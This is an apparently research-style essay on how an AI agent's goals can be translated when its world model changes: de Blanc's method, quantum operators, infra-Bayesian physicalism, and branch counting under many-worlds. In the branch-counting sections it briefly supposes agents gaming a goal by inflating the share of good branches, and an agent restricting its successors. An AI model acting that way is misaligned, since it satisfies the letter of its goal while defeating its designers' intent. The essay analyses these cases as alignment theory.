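De Blanc worked out this approach for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. A model with $n$ states has an $n\times n$ matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a single matrix $A$. The columns of $T^x$ give the probabilities of the next state, and the columns of $A$ give the probabilities of the observations. The agent keeps the same sensors and motors, so the lists of actions and observations stay fixed when the model changes.

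Let $O_0$ be the old model and $O_1$ the new one. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of $O_1$ into a probability distribution over the states of $O_0$. The new utility of a state $s$ is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_r \phi_{rs}\,U_0(r).$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names the programmers gave the states, and it should be nearly one-to-one if the models are nearly identical. De Blanc therefore adds a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, and chooses the pair that minimizes

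$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, apparently by mistake, since the matrix sizes then don't match.) $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns. The first sum compares two predictions of an action's result in the new model. One uses the new model directly, and the other translates the state into the old model, applies the action there and translates back. The next term does the same for observations, and the last two reverse the roles of the models.

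In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck in several different places, so de Blanc kept the best of ten runs:

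| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still walks to the right end, although the match is poor in the middle. A step right from square 3 leads to square 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives this result a probability of only 0.36 and gives the far end a probability of about one half. The goal still works because it concerns a square that the agent can recognize by sight.

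The fixed actions and observations help identify the correct map. The corridor is symmetric, so without them a map that swapped left and right would score just as well. A similar problem arises with a sealed box if no action could ever reveal whether the diamond is inside and the two cases otherwise behave alike. A map that swaps "diamond in the box" with "box empty" then scores the same as the correct one, and the agent might guard an empty box.

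De Blanc says the method is computationally intractable for large models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader considers any search for an algorithm premature because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asks why de Blanc chose this divergence, which is not symmetric. The choice matters because the divergence is 1 bit when a fair coin is used to approximate a certain outcome, but infinite when a certain outcome is used to approximate a fair coin.

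Colthurst (2013) would not construct $\phi$, because the evidence that persuades a scientist to change theories usually suggests how the old and new theories are related. Special relativity, for example, limits relative speeds to the speed of light and also explains how to combine them. Colthurst's larger complaint is that the translated utility function may be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. If $\phi$ matches two new states to the same old state, the formula must give them equal utility, however different they turn out to be. If $\phi$ maps both carbon-12 and carbon-14 to the old "carbon", carbon-14 counts toward the goal whether or not the agent would want it to.

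### Why the method fails for quantum states

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy makes a more basic objection in a review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Kosoy writes that de Blanc's proposal does not apply because the quantum ontology is not a Markov decision process. In such a process, the world is always in one of the model's states, and the present state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state.

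Some quantum operations on the single atom in its container cannot be described by a matrix of probabilities for left and right. Suppose an operation turns $|L\rangle$ into $|+\rangle$ and $|R\rangle$ into $|-\rangle$. After one use, an observer finds the atom in each half with probability 1/2, wherever it started. In a model whose only states are "left" and "right", every entry of the matrix must therefore be 1/2, so two uses also give 1/2. But in quantum theory the second use turns $|+\rangle$ back into $|L\rangle$, so an atom that started on the left is certain to be on the left again.

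Treating every quantum state as a separate state of the model would avoid the contradiction, but the model would then have infinitely many states, most of them superpositions with no counterpart in the old model.

Decoherence partly solves this problem, although this is an inference and not part of either proposal. If a hundred photons scatter off the atom between the two uses, the chance of finding it on the left is $(1+R_N)/2$, or about 0.50001, almost exactly the value the matrix gives. De Blanc's method could therefore apply approximately to a quantum model that someone had already reduced to decohered positions, but choosing those positions is most of the task.

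### Agents that never change their ontology

Some agents would never translate their goals. If the programmers write both the prior and the goal in one ontology, the agent cannot switch to another. It either becomes more and more confused or explains the new evidence in terms of the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does by positing an enormous classical computer. Its utility function stays well defined, so there is no crisis to notice, even though the goal no longer concerns the world the programmers had in mind.

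De Blanc's agent avoids this because it starts with a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmers write the utility function for one of them, and a program translates it into all the others before the agent starts running. This protects the goal only if the agent changes to an ontology the programmers included, so programmers in 1900 would have had to include quantum mechanics.

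Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a standard that any translation should meet. It is modeled on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still reproduce familiar observations. For example, heliocentric astronomy has to explain why the sun appears to rise and set. Similarly, learning what things are made of should, by default, leave people caring about the same things as before. Most people would accept this for diamonds, but the standard doesn't specify how an agent could identify diamonds in a quantum model.

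Arbital's entry on ontology identification suggests that programmers describe the structure of a carbon atom without naming its parts, as a cluster of six things of each of three kinds, bonded to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. A program would search the agent's model for whatever fits this description, and search again whenever the model changed. Every hypothesis would have to be in a language that makes such structure visible. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables that influence one another over time. Even this could fail if the simplest network simulated another program that in turn simulated the world.

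When several things fit the description, Arbital would have the agent ask the programmers instead of averaging over the candidates. But the programmers are also objects in the model, and an agent that had lost track of carbon could lose track of them too. In a quantum model, the agent would also have to search within each branch, so it would need to find the branches first.

### A goal written as an operator

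In the same review, Kosoy also discusses making the utility function an operator on the space of quantum states. This addresses a weakness of the Copenhagen interpretation, which gives probabilities for observations and describes the state as collapsing after each one. That is enough for an agent that cares only about what it observes, but it doesn't define an expected utility for a diamond that nobody will ever see.

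The operator $\hat U$ has to be self-adjoint, meaning that it equals its own conjugate transpose. This guarantees that its average value, $\langle\psi|\hat U|\psi\rangle$, is a real number, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If the goal is that a single atom is on the left, the operator is

$$P_L=|L\rangle\langle L|=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its average in the state $a|L\rangle+b|R\rangle$ is $|a|^2$.

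For the diamond, let $r$ stand for the positions of all the particles, and let $g(r)$ be the same yes-or-no function as in the classical goal. Then

$$P_{\text{in}}=\int g(r)\,|r\rangle\langle r|\,dr,\qquad \langle\psi|P_{\text{in}}|\psi\rangle=\int g(r)\,|\psi(r)|^2\,dr.$$

The average is the probability that a measurement of every position would find the diamond in the box. Bohm's theory gives the same number.

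In terms of branches, with $\psi=\sum_i\psi_i$,

$$\langle\psi|P_{\text{in}}|\psi\rangle=\sum_i\langle\psi_i|P_{\text{in}}|\psi_i\rangle+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle\psi_i|P_{\text{in}}|\psi_j\rangle.$$

If the diamond is definitely inside or outside the box in each branch, $P_{\text{in}}$ multiplies each branch by 1 or 0, respectively. The second sum vanishes because different branches are orthogonal, and the first sum is the total weight of the branches with the diamond inside. For example, if a quantum coin toss sends a thief to steal the diamond in branches with total weight 0.3, the result is 0.7.

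If its goal depends on branches only through their weights, an agent that has $P_{\text{in}}$ can calculate its expected utility without dividing the state into branches, a step that seemed unavoidable at the outset.

Goals that cover a period of time can also take this form. If $P_{\text{in}}(t)$ is the operator for time $t$, the operator

$$\hat U=\frac1T\int_0^T P_{\text{in}}(t)\,dt$$

rewards the average share of the night that the diamond spends in the box. It only adds up values for single moments, so it is well defined even where the consistency condition for histories fails. It is a different goal from keeping the diamond there all night, however. It gives the same score to a 10 percent chance that the diamond is missing throughout as to a certainty that it is missing for a tenth of the time.

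De Blanc's temperature goal is less straightforward, because it depends on where atoms are and how fast they move. Position and momentum do not commute in quantum theory, so one classical quantity can correspond to several operators. Let $f(x)$ be 1 inside the region and fall smoothly to 0 at its edge. In one dimension, two candidates for an atom's kinetic energy inside the region are

$$\frac{1}{4m}\big(fp^2+p^2f\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2m}\,p\,f\,p.$$

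They are identical in classical physics but differ by $\hbar^2f''/4m$ in quantum theory. For a carbon atom and an edge one micrometer wide, the difference is less than a billionth of the typical thermal energy at room temperature. That is too small to affect any thermostat, but the old goal does not determine which operator is correct.

### How would the agent choose the operator?

The formula for $P_{\text{in}}$ uses positions, so the agent must already know which part of its new model represents position. Kosoy raises this as the main objection to operator-valued goals. An agent that did not start out knowing quantum mechanics has no evident way to put its values into quantum form, so it faces the ontological crisis again.

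Even one atom allows a continuous range of choices, since every angle $\theta$ defines a projection onto the state $\cos\theta\,|L\rangle+\sin\theta\,|R\rangle$. The projection at 0 degrees tests whether the atom is on the left, and the one at 45 degrees tests for $|+\rangle$. All of these operators are equally valid mathematically. A diamond allows far more, and Stoica's argument implies that the Hamiltonian and the quantum state alone cannot single out the right one.

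Physicists developed quantum mechanics by starting with the classical theory and replacing its positions with position operators. They did not face this problem because they got the translation along with the new theory, much as Colthurst describes. An agent that discovered its quantum model by searching through programs might have no such connection to its old model.

The physicists' criteria could narrow the search by serving as conditions on a candidate projection $P$, though none of these physicists proposes using them this way. Decoherence requires $P$ to commute, at least nearly, with the interaction between the system and its surroundings, which rules out the test for $|+\rangle$ in a lit room. Redundancy requires records in several separate regions to select the same part of the state as $P$ does, and under Riedel's conditions all the facts that meet this requirement are compatible.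 The complexity criterion requires "yes" and "no" to be easy to tell apart but very hard to swap.

Effective field theory suggests building $P$ from large-scale densities, since these hardly depend on short-distance physics. For example, the agent could count the carbon nuclei in the box and the pairs of carbon nuclei less than 0.2 nanometers apart. A one-carat diamond has about $10^{22}$ nuclei and $2\times10^{22}$ such pairs, because each atom has four close neighbors. The same amount of graphite has only $1.5\times10^{22}$ pairs, and the carbon dioxide left by a burned diamond has practically none. $P$ could then require both counts to be at least 99 percent of the diamond's values. This projection can be defined without listing the diamond's atoms, and it does not change if two carbon nuclei trade places.

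But more than one projection can meet these conditions. "The screen shows a diamond" and "half the diamond is in the box" also correspond to projections that do. Natural latents give some reason to expect that a redundant fact has a counterpart in the new model, but the agent must still use the old goal to decide which of the remaining candidates the programmers meant.

### Goals about computations

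Kosoy's own proposal defines the goal without reference to physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) object to any method that, like de Blanc's, gives each physical hypothesis a map to a fixed set of valued states. Once a hypothesis defines paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a law that the strength of electromagnetism changes if all paperclips are red. An agent that prefers short hypotheses would give such absurd laws too much weight.

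In the theory Kosoy now calls formal computational realism, a goal depends on which computations the universe contains. When asked how the theory solves ontology identification, Kosoy replied that it is based on computations being the correct ontology, and that it then translates other ontologies into this one. A change of physics cannot make the goal undefined, but this depends on the assumption that everything worth valuing is a computation.

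The agent does not know which complete table of the outputs of all relevant programs is correct, but it has beliefs about this. It also has beliefs about the set of tables that the physical world leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains this set with the product of 7 and 9. If every table left open contains the answer 63, the universe runs the calculation. If the tables disagree, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so no one has worked it out, no calculator has displayed it, and no one has arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The agent tries to minimize a loss function that takes only the correct table and the set as inputs.

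The bridge transform calculates this set from the agent's beliefs about physics. It tests whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp glows green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Otherwise it glows red. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for green and 0.1 for red, a total of 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in cases like this, the highest probability that the universe is not running the program equals the overlap. The overlap would be 1 if the output didn't affect the lamp's color and 0 if the color always revealed the output.

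The theory uses a highest probability because its agents work with sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one, an approach called infra-Bayesianism. The bridge transform depends on this approach, because an ordinary Bayesian agent would conclude that almost every program is always running.

One of the theorems comes close to the guarantee needed to preserve a goal when physics changes. Suppose that one model describes the world in terms of large objects and another in terms of atoms, and that the two are perfectly consistent. If the first model implies that the universe runs a certain program, the second does too. This holds as long as some coarse-graining connects the models, even if the agent doesn't know how the atoms form the objects. However, the agent must know how the new physics depends on the outputs of the programs that define its goal.

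### What happens in a quantum universe

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to an agent that observes a quantum environment, acts on it and records everything on a memory tape. The combined system of agent and environment evolves without collapse. The agent expects each of the system's observables to follow the Born rule but assumes nothing about how different observables are correlated. The model therefore needs no preferred basis or list of branches, although it starts with a fixed division between agent and environment.

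A history of observations is realized if the universe runs the agent's own program on that history. Let $p$ be the Copenhagen probability that the agent's history belongs to a certain group, and let $u$ be the highest probability that no history in the group is realized. (The highest probability that one is realized is always 1, since a closer look at the world might reveal more computations.) Exact agreement with Copenhagen would mean $u=1-p$. This turns out to be false in general, but the proof's estimates give the bounds

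$$1-\sqrt{p(2-p)}\;\le\;u\;\le\;1-p.$$

Both bounds follow from the same kind of overlap as in the lamp example. If two policies, or rules for choosing actions, differ only in what the agent does after a history in the group, reading the memory tape gives results that overlap by $1-p$, which is the upper bound. Other measurements may distinguish the policies better. The final quantum states share a component of squared length $1-p$ and are otherwise orthogonal. For two such states, the best measurement reduces the overlap to $1-\sqrt{1-(1-p)^2}$, which is the lower bound.

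For a qubit with an even chance of giving 0 or 1, $u$ is about 0.13, where Copenhagen would give 0.5. The agent also cannot assume that only one of its possible histories is realized, so the theory is a form of many-worlds. The two interpretations give closer values for very unlikely observations. If $p$ is one in 10,000, $u$ lies between 0.986 and 0.9999. Loosely speaking, branches can also disappear, because it can be harder to leave an unfinished history unrealized than to leave all of its continuations unrealized.

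The two interpretations agree more closely on which policies are best than on probabilities. Suppose that the agent incurs a loss at every step, that each observation fully determines the state of the environment, and that the agent has some chance of getting from any state to any other. The gap between the lowest total losses under the two interpretations then grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the gap per step shrinks to zero. The same policies are therefore optimal in the long run under both.

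If the agent cannot get back from some states, the losses under Copenhagen and this theory can differ permanently. For a single measurement of the qubit, with a loss of 1 for one result and 0 for the other, the expected loss is 0.5 under Copenhagen but only about 0.13 in this theory, because the original version counts the loss of the agent's best-off copy. The theft of a diamond may also be irreversible. If an agent looks into the box after the thief's coin toss and incurs a loss of 1 when the box is empty, the expected loss is 0.3 under Copenhagen, while the bounds permit any value from about 0.05 to 0.3. An agent using this theory might therefore spend less on protecting the diamond.

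### Goals that are hard to express as computations

In the original theory, running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It must value having both experiences at least as much as having only one, and having either one at least as much as having neither, however unpleasant the red room is. So the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. A goal of preventing suffering does not fit this rule, and Kosoy and Appel find the rule odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

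The rule comes from a limitation of the bridge transform, which can show that the universe definitely runs a program but never that it definitely does not. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduces a "conservative" transform that assumes no more computation than the physics requires, so that a goal can treat some computations as bad. The drawback is that better information can now add possibilities, which the original transform never allowed. For example, suppose a universe has only one possible physical state and therefore cannot record anything. An agent that doesn't know a program's output concludes that the program is not running, but one that knows the output concludes that it is. Kosoy also says that someone needs to recheck the quantum results for the newer version.

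To specify a diamond maximizer, Kosoy and Appel would pick a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear definition and write a program that simulates it. A history containing diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation. They worked out the details for gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life. "Diamond" can be defined in classical physics or in quantum chemistry. The two definitions may be equivalent in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition. They do not know how to handle a definition based on a theory with random events.

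The old goal then needs no rewriting, because the old physics remains part of its definition. But the new universe has to run the old program. A classical simulation of every atom in a diamond would output exact positions, which a real diamond does not have, so a quantum universe would presumably not run it. It is more likely to run a program that tracks only whether the diamond stays in the box. Choosing such a program means deciding which large-scale facts to keep and how much detail to drop. The physicists' criteria for emergent objects are meant to guide this kind of choice.

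Another reason goals about particular physical things are a poor fit is that, in this theory, a computation counts wherever and however the universe runs it, and running the same program twice reveals nothing new. An agent with such a goal has no reason to prefer a real diamond to an exact simulation of one, or two identical diamonds in identical boxes to one. It would have no objection if a thief replaced the diamond with a computer running a sufficiently detailed simulation of the diamond and its box.

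## Can a goal depend on how many branches there are?

If every branch is real, as many-worlds theorists hold, a diamond can be safe in some branches and stolen in others. An agent that believes this could rank its plans by the total weight of the branches with the diamond in the box, which the operator $P_{\text{in}}$ gives. It could also rank them by the number of such branches. Counting has some appeal, because a low-weight branch still contains a whole diamond, and nobody in that branch could tell that its weight was low.

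### One choice, three descriptions

Suppose a quantum measurement gives "up" with weight 2/3 and "down" with weight 1/3. Plan A keeps the diamond in the box if the result is "up", and plan B keeps it there if the result is "down". Otherwise a thief takes it. Plan B costs slightly more. An agent that counts good branches must first decide how finely to describe the room, and with some invented but possible numbers it might find this:

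| Level of detail | Good branches under plan A | Good branches under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Result and dust | 10 of 1,010 | 1,000 of 1,010 |
| Result, dust and air currents | 5 million of 6 million | 1 million of 6 million |

If the agent describes only the result, the plans tie and it chooses plan A, which is cheaper. If it includes the dust, it switches to plan B, and if it adds the air currents, it switches back. Neither the plans nor the quantum state has changed. The weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 because finer branches divide the weight of the branch they came from among them.

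Decoherence limits how finely one can divide the state, but it allows many levels of detail, and physics doesn't settle which one to use. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, says branching happens trillions of times per second or more, and adds that any count is arbitrary. Supporters of many worlds also disagree about what counts as a world. Vaidman (2024), in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, distinguishes worlds by the positions of macroscopic objects, and contrasts this with Vlatko Vedral's view that each track of an alpha particle can be a different world.

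Even with a fixed level of detail, the branch count jumps when the quantum state changes smoothly, a defect that Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, considers decisive. If the weight of "stolen" falls from one half to $10^{-20}$, the number of branches with a theft stays the same. That number drops to zero only if the weight is exactly zero, which real equipment never achieves. An agent that counted branches would therefore see no benefit in making a theft a trillion times less likely.

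An agent that aimed to raise the share of good branches could also easily cheat. In an example of Wallace's, a measurement with two results leads to a reward in one branch, so half the branches are good. If the agent's successor in the good branch makes another two-way measurement, two out of three branches are good. After ten rounds of such measurements in every good branch, the share is 1,024 out of 1,025, although the total weight of the branches with the reward hasn't changed.

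One could block this by giving the results of each measurement equal shares. The two good branches after the second measurement then get one quarter each, and the bad one stays at one half. But this rule still ignores the size of the amplitudes, and Saunders cites a proof by Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent in a branching world must weight outcomes by the Born rule, and Wallace turned the argument into a formal proof. Both wanted to explain probability in many-worlds theories. Applying the result to an artificial agent's goal is a small inference, because the theorem is already about what an agent should prefer.

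Ordinary decision theory shows that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences behaves as if it maximized expected utility for some set of probabilities. It doesn't determine what those probabilities are, so an agent can be 99 percent confident that a fair coin will land heads without breaking the theory's rules. Wallace's theorem specifies the probabilities that a many-worlds agent must use.

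The agent in the theorem knows the quantum state of its branch and chooses among physical operations, called acts. An act leaves successors of the agent in various branches with various rewards. The agent can deliver any reward, split its branch in any proportions, and erase the record of a measurement. Its preferences must meet these conditions:

- Ordering: if it prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third.
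- Diachronic consistency: if its successors in every branch would prefer one way of continuing to another, it prefers that continuation too.
- Branching indifference: it does not care about branching that leaves everyone's reward unchanged.
- State supervenience: its preferences depend only on the physical states that acts produce, however anyone describes the acts.
- Macrostate indifference: it does not care about microscopic details too fine for it to control.
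- Continuity: a small enough change to two acts does not reverse its preference between them.

The proof begins with equal weights. Suppose a measurement has results $+$ and $-$. Act $A$ keeps the diamond in the box on $+$, and act $B$ keeps it there on $-$:

$$A:\ \frac{|+\rangle|\text{in}\rangle+|-\rangle|\text{out}\rangle}{\sqrt2},\qquad B:\ \frac{|-\rangle|\text{in}\rangle+|+\rangle|\text{out}\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

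1. In each branch, the successor can erase the measurement result and leave the diamond where it is. Both acts then end in the same state, $(|0\rangle|\text{in}\rangle+|0'\rangle|\text{out}\rangle)/\sqrt2$.
2. Erasure changes no rewards, so by branching indifference the successors don't care whether it happens.
3. By diachronic consistency, the original agent doesn't care either. It values $A$ the same as $A$ with erasure, and $B$ the same as $B$ with erasure.
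4. By state supervenience, it values the two erased versions equally, because they are the same physical state. By ordering, it is indifferent between $A$ and $B$.

For unequal weights, let act $C$ keep the diamond in the box with weight 2/3. The successor in the good branch can measure an unrelated particle that has two equally weighted results, $X$ and $Y$:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|+\rangle|\text{in}\rangle\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|X\rangle|\text{in}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|Y\rangle|\text{in}\rangle.$$

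There are now three branches, each with weight 1/3, and two of them contain the diamond. The extra measurement changed no rewards, so the agent must value $C$ exactly as much as an act that keeps the diamond in two of three equally weighted branches.

The same method works for any weights. Suppose one act keeps the diamond in branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and another keeps it in two branches of weight 1/3. Splitting each branch of the first act in half gives weights of 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Splitting each branch of the second act in the ratio three to one gives the same list. The agent must be indifferent between the two acts, because only the total weight of the branches with the diamond matters, and it is 2/3 for both.

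Wallace then shows that the agent must prefer more weight on the better of two rewards, and uses this to define utilities. Suppose a perfect diamond has utility 1 and an empty box has utility 0. A chipped diamond has utility 0.6 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and getting a perfect diamond with weight 0.6 and an empty box with weight 0.4. The agent must then always choose the option with the highest expected utility, using the weights given by the Born rule.

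Branch counting violates both branching indifference and diachronic consistency, since an irrelevant measurement in the good branch raises that branch's score. Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Branching happens all the time, and no agent can control or measure how much occurs, so no agent could act on a preference about it. He defends diachronic consistency similarly, arguing that an agent in constant conflict with its successors could not carry out a plan.

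### Must an agent care about weight?

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rival, which Wallace calls the fatness rule. The agent multiplies each branch's weight by its own body mass there, because there is more of the agent in a branch where it is heavier. If two branches have equal weight and the agent's mass is 100 kilograms in one and 50 in the other, they count for 2/3 and 1/3. Wallace replies that this breaks diachronic consistency. The agent doesn't care about its mass for its own sake, but it wants its successors to gain mass in good branches and lose it in bad ones, so that the good branches count for more. It would have to force them to do so.

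Price (2008) raises a more serious worry in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. We can mostly ignore an unlikely victim if there is only one world, because that victim probably won't exist. But in many worlds the victim of a low-weight outcome certainly exists, so it is unclear why a low weight should make the harm matter less. Price imagines losing a leg to a shark and accepting a replacement, then learning that the surgeons will get it by copying the whole patient and taking the copy's leg. Even if the copy woke up in a branch of very low weight, the deal would seem worse than an ordinary surgical risk.

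Price concludes that an agent may reasonably care about how goods are spread over branches, much as a parent may care about fairness between children. Leaving six children \$1,100 each and the seventh \$1,000 makes nobody worse off than leaving all seven \$1,000 each, but many people would think it unjust.

Wallace answers that a utility function can represent much of this concern. An agent that hates to see any successor suffer can assign suffering a very low utility and still weight branches by the Born rule. If it refuses to accept suffering in any branch, however small the branch's weight, it violates continuity. Wallace allows that infinite utilities could handle even this case, though the mathematics would be more complicated.

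But Price's main point still holds. Maximizing weighted utility is a preference about the whole quantum state, and rationality governs how agents act on their preferences but doesn't determine which ones they have. Adam Elga gave the example of someone who likes both physics and history and would be happiest if half of their successors studied physics and half studied history. Wallace objects that the history students would have a reason to switch, unless studying history because of the split counts as a different reward from just studying history. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, sees nothing irrational in wanting variety while knowing that some successors will resent their part in it.

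Kent also describes rival rules that use the weights differently. A percentile rule, for example, might judge each act by the outcome that 95 percent of the weight equals or exceeds. This rule ignores branches of tiny weight, which often makes it easier to apply than expected utility, but it breaks diachronic consistency. Suppose an agent can earn money by leaving the box unlocked, with a theft in 1 percent of the weight each night. It accepts if it decides one night at a time but refuses if it has to decide for thirty nights at once, because a theft would then occur in about 26 percent of the weight. Kent admits this is some reason to want consistency, but points out that human values change over time and constantly violate it.

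Kent also objects that Wallace applies a double standard. Wallace rejects branch counting because branches have no precise definition, but then their weights have none either. We may only know that a weight lies between $p-\epsilon$ and $p+\epsilon$, and no calculation can reduce $\epsilon$ to zero. There could then be a long chain of acts in which nobody can say which of two neighbors is better, although the first act is clearly better than the last. An agent that treats neighbors as equally good violates the ordering condition, which the proof needs from its first step.

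Critics have challenged most of the other conditions too. Blackshaw and Franklin report objections that state supervenience lacks justification and that the argument is circular because decoherence already relies on the Born rule to determine which interference is negligible. Saunders replies that "negligible" refers to the length of a vector, which is not a probability. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) finds problems in the formal proof and suggests corrections. Its 2018 sequel accepts the mathematics but denies that the axioms show what it would be rational to do.

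*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that if all branches are equally real, probability can enter the many-worlds theory only by giving them equal weight, so the theory is false if the branches can't be counted coherently. An agent could avoid this dispute if its goal made sense whether or not the other branches existed.

### Better ways to count

*The Everett Interpretation* (2021) asks whether some way of counting might give ratios that don't depend on the level of detail. Saunders found one by borrowing a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who counted the microscopic states of a gas by dividing the range of possible states into cells of equal volume. Saunders divides the quantum state into decohering histories of equal amplitude. Each branch must satisfy

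$$\big\|C_\alpha|\psi\rangle\big\|=\tau,$$

where $C_\alpha$ is the chain of projections that defines the history and $\tau$ is a small fixed length. If a type of outcome has total weight $w$, it contains about $w/\tau^2$ branches. For plans A and B, a unit of $\tau^2=1/3{,}000$ gives 2,000 "up" branches and 1,000 "down" branches. Halving $\tau^2$ gives 4,000 and 2,000. The numbers depend on the unit, but their ratio is always two to one, as the Born rule requires, apart from rounding errors.

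The unit can't be arbitrarily small, because histories that are divided too finely stop decohering. Longer histories allow smaller units, since the branches keep splitting. Later measurements don't change the ratios, because they add branches to each outcome in proportion to its weight.

An obvious objection is that Saunders's derivation of the Born rule is circular, because he chooses branches of equal amplitude to count. Saunders answers that amplitude, unlike body mass, is part of the structure of the quantum state, and that Boltzmann's method has a long record of success in physics. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that the rule follows neither from quantum mechanics nor from the idea that probabilities are frequencies. Vaidman doubts that any count can explain probability when all outcomes occur. Saunders accepts that something like Wallace's argument is still needed to explain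 why an agent should treat branches of equal amplitude equally.

The complaint about circularity matters little for a goal. An agent that maximizes the share of good branches on Saunders's count will make the same choices, apart from rounding, as one that maximizes their weight, so counting this way neither helps nor harms the agent. Maximizing the *number* of good branches would still be unsafe, because that number depends on $\tau$.

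Kent suggests counting future selves instead of branches. An observer who sees one of three results has three possible memories afterward, however many branches contain each one. This would suit a computer, whose memory has a definite number of possible states. But storing twenty random quantum bits would give the agent about a million future selves, so the count is as easy to inflate as the number of branches. The count also ignores amplitude, so it would include almost every memory state, since tiny hardware errors would give almost all of them some weight.

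The programmers could instead choose one set of histories and tell the agent to count the branches in that set. Kent describes an agent that does this for aesthetic reasons. Fixing the set makes the count definite, but the choice of set becomes part of the goal, and someone has to translate it whenever the physics in the world model changes.

Price also considers the view that every outcome with nonzero weight deserves consideration, without comparing outcomes numerically. This view doesn't require counting branches, but it has the same problem with smooth changes. Quantum states spread out, so almost every outcome has some tiny weight, and "the diamond is stolen" would deserve consideration under every plan.

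### Rational, or only well defined?

The programmers do not have to settle what rationality requires, because they can write the Born weights into the goal. What they need is a goal whose answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. The number of good branches fails this test even if caring about it would be perfectly rational. The total weight passes it to a good approximation. For a projection $P$ and two normalized states,

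$$\big|\langle\psi|P|\psi\rangle-\langle\psi'|P|\psi'\rangle\big|\le 2\,\|\psi-\psi'\|,$$

so if the agent's estimate of the state is off by one part in a million, the weight is off by at most two parts in a million. Regrouping the branches changes their total weight only by the interference between them, which decoherence makes tiny. Kent is right that weights are slightly vague, but the vagueness is of a different order. An error of $\epsilon$ in a weight matters only when two plans are almost equally good, whereas a change in the level of detail can multiply a count by a thousand.

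However, small errors are harmless only if utilities are bounded. In one of Kent's examples, a branch with weight $10^{-25}$ and utility $-10^{30}$ lowers the expected utility by 100,000. If there are branches of weight $2^{-n}$ and utility $-3^n$ for every large $n$, the sum has no finite value. The goal of keeping one diamond in a box avoids this problem because its utility is always between 0 and 1, but the diamond maximizer's goal doesn't, unless something limits how much diamond there can be.

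A goal must therefore use the weights to be well defined, but averaging over them is a further choice. The percentile rule depends only on the weights of outcomes, so finer branching does not affect it, but it breaks Wallace's axioms. A rule that accepts any plan with a theft in less than a millionth of the weight, and treats all such plans as equal, also breaks them. Designers who reject these rules need a reason other than vagueness. One practical reason is diachronic consistency. An agent that would refuse thirty nights of risk, but whose successors would accept each night separately, has a motive to restrict what its successors can do.

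Goals about how diamonds are spread over branches have another weakness because they depend on the interpretation of quantum theory. Price suggests that someone who believes in many worlds might enter a lottery to ensure that one successor wins, at a small cost to all the others. An agent that wanted at least one branch to contain a huge diamond could likewise stake its only diamond on a quantum lottery with odds of a million to one. If it later adopted Bohm's theory, in which the particles occupy a single branch, it would conclude that it had almost certainly lost its diamond.

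## Could a capable agent undo the conditions its goal relies on?

Interference between the states "the diamond is in the box" and "the diamond is outside it" becomes hard to detect but never strictly disappears, and whether it is too hard to detect depends on the agent's abilities. Decoherence, redundant records and circuit complexity all describe what is typical or feasible, so an agent with better technology than ours might undo the conditions that give its goal a meaning.

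### Reviving Schrödinger's cat

Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a superposition of alive and dead. In *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020) asked how hard it would be to distinguish this superposition from a coin toss between a live cat and a dead one. They proved that anyone with a circuit for doing so could bring a dead cat back to life with a circuit only slightly larger.

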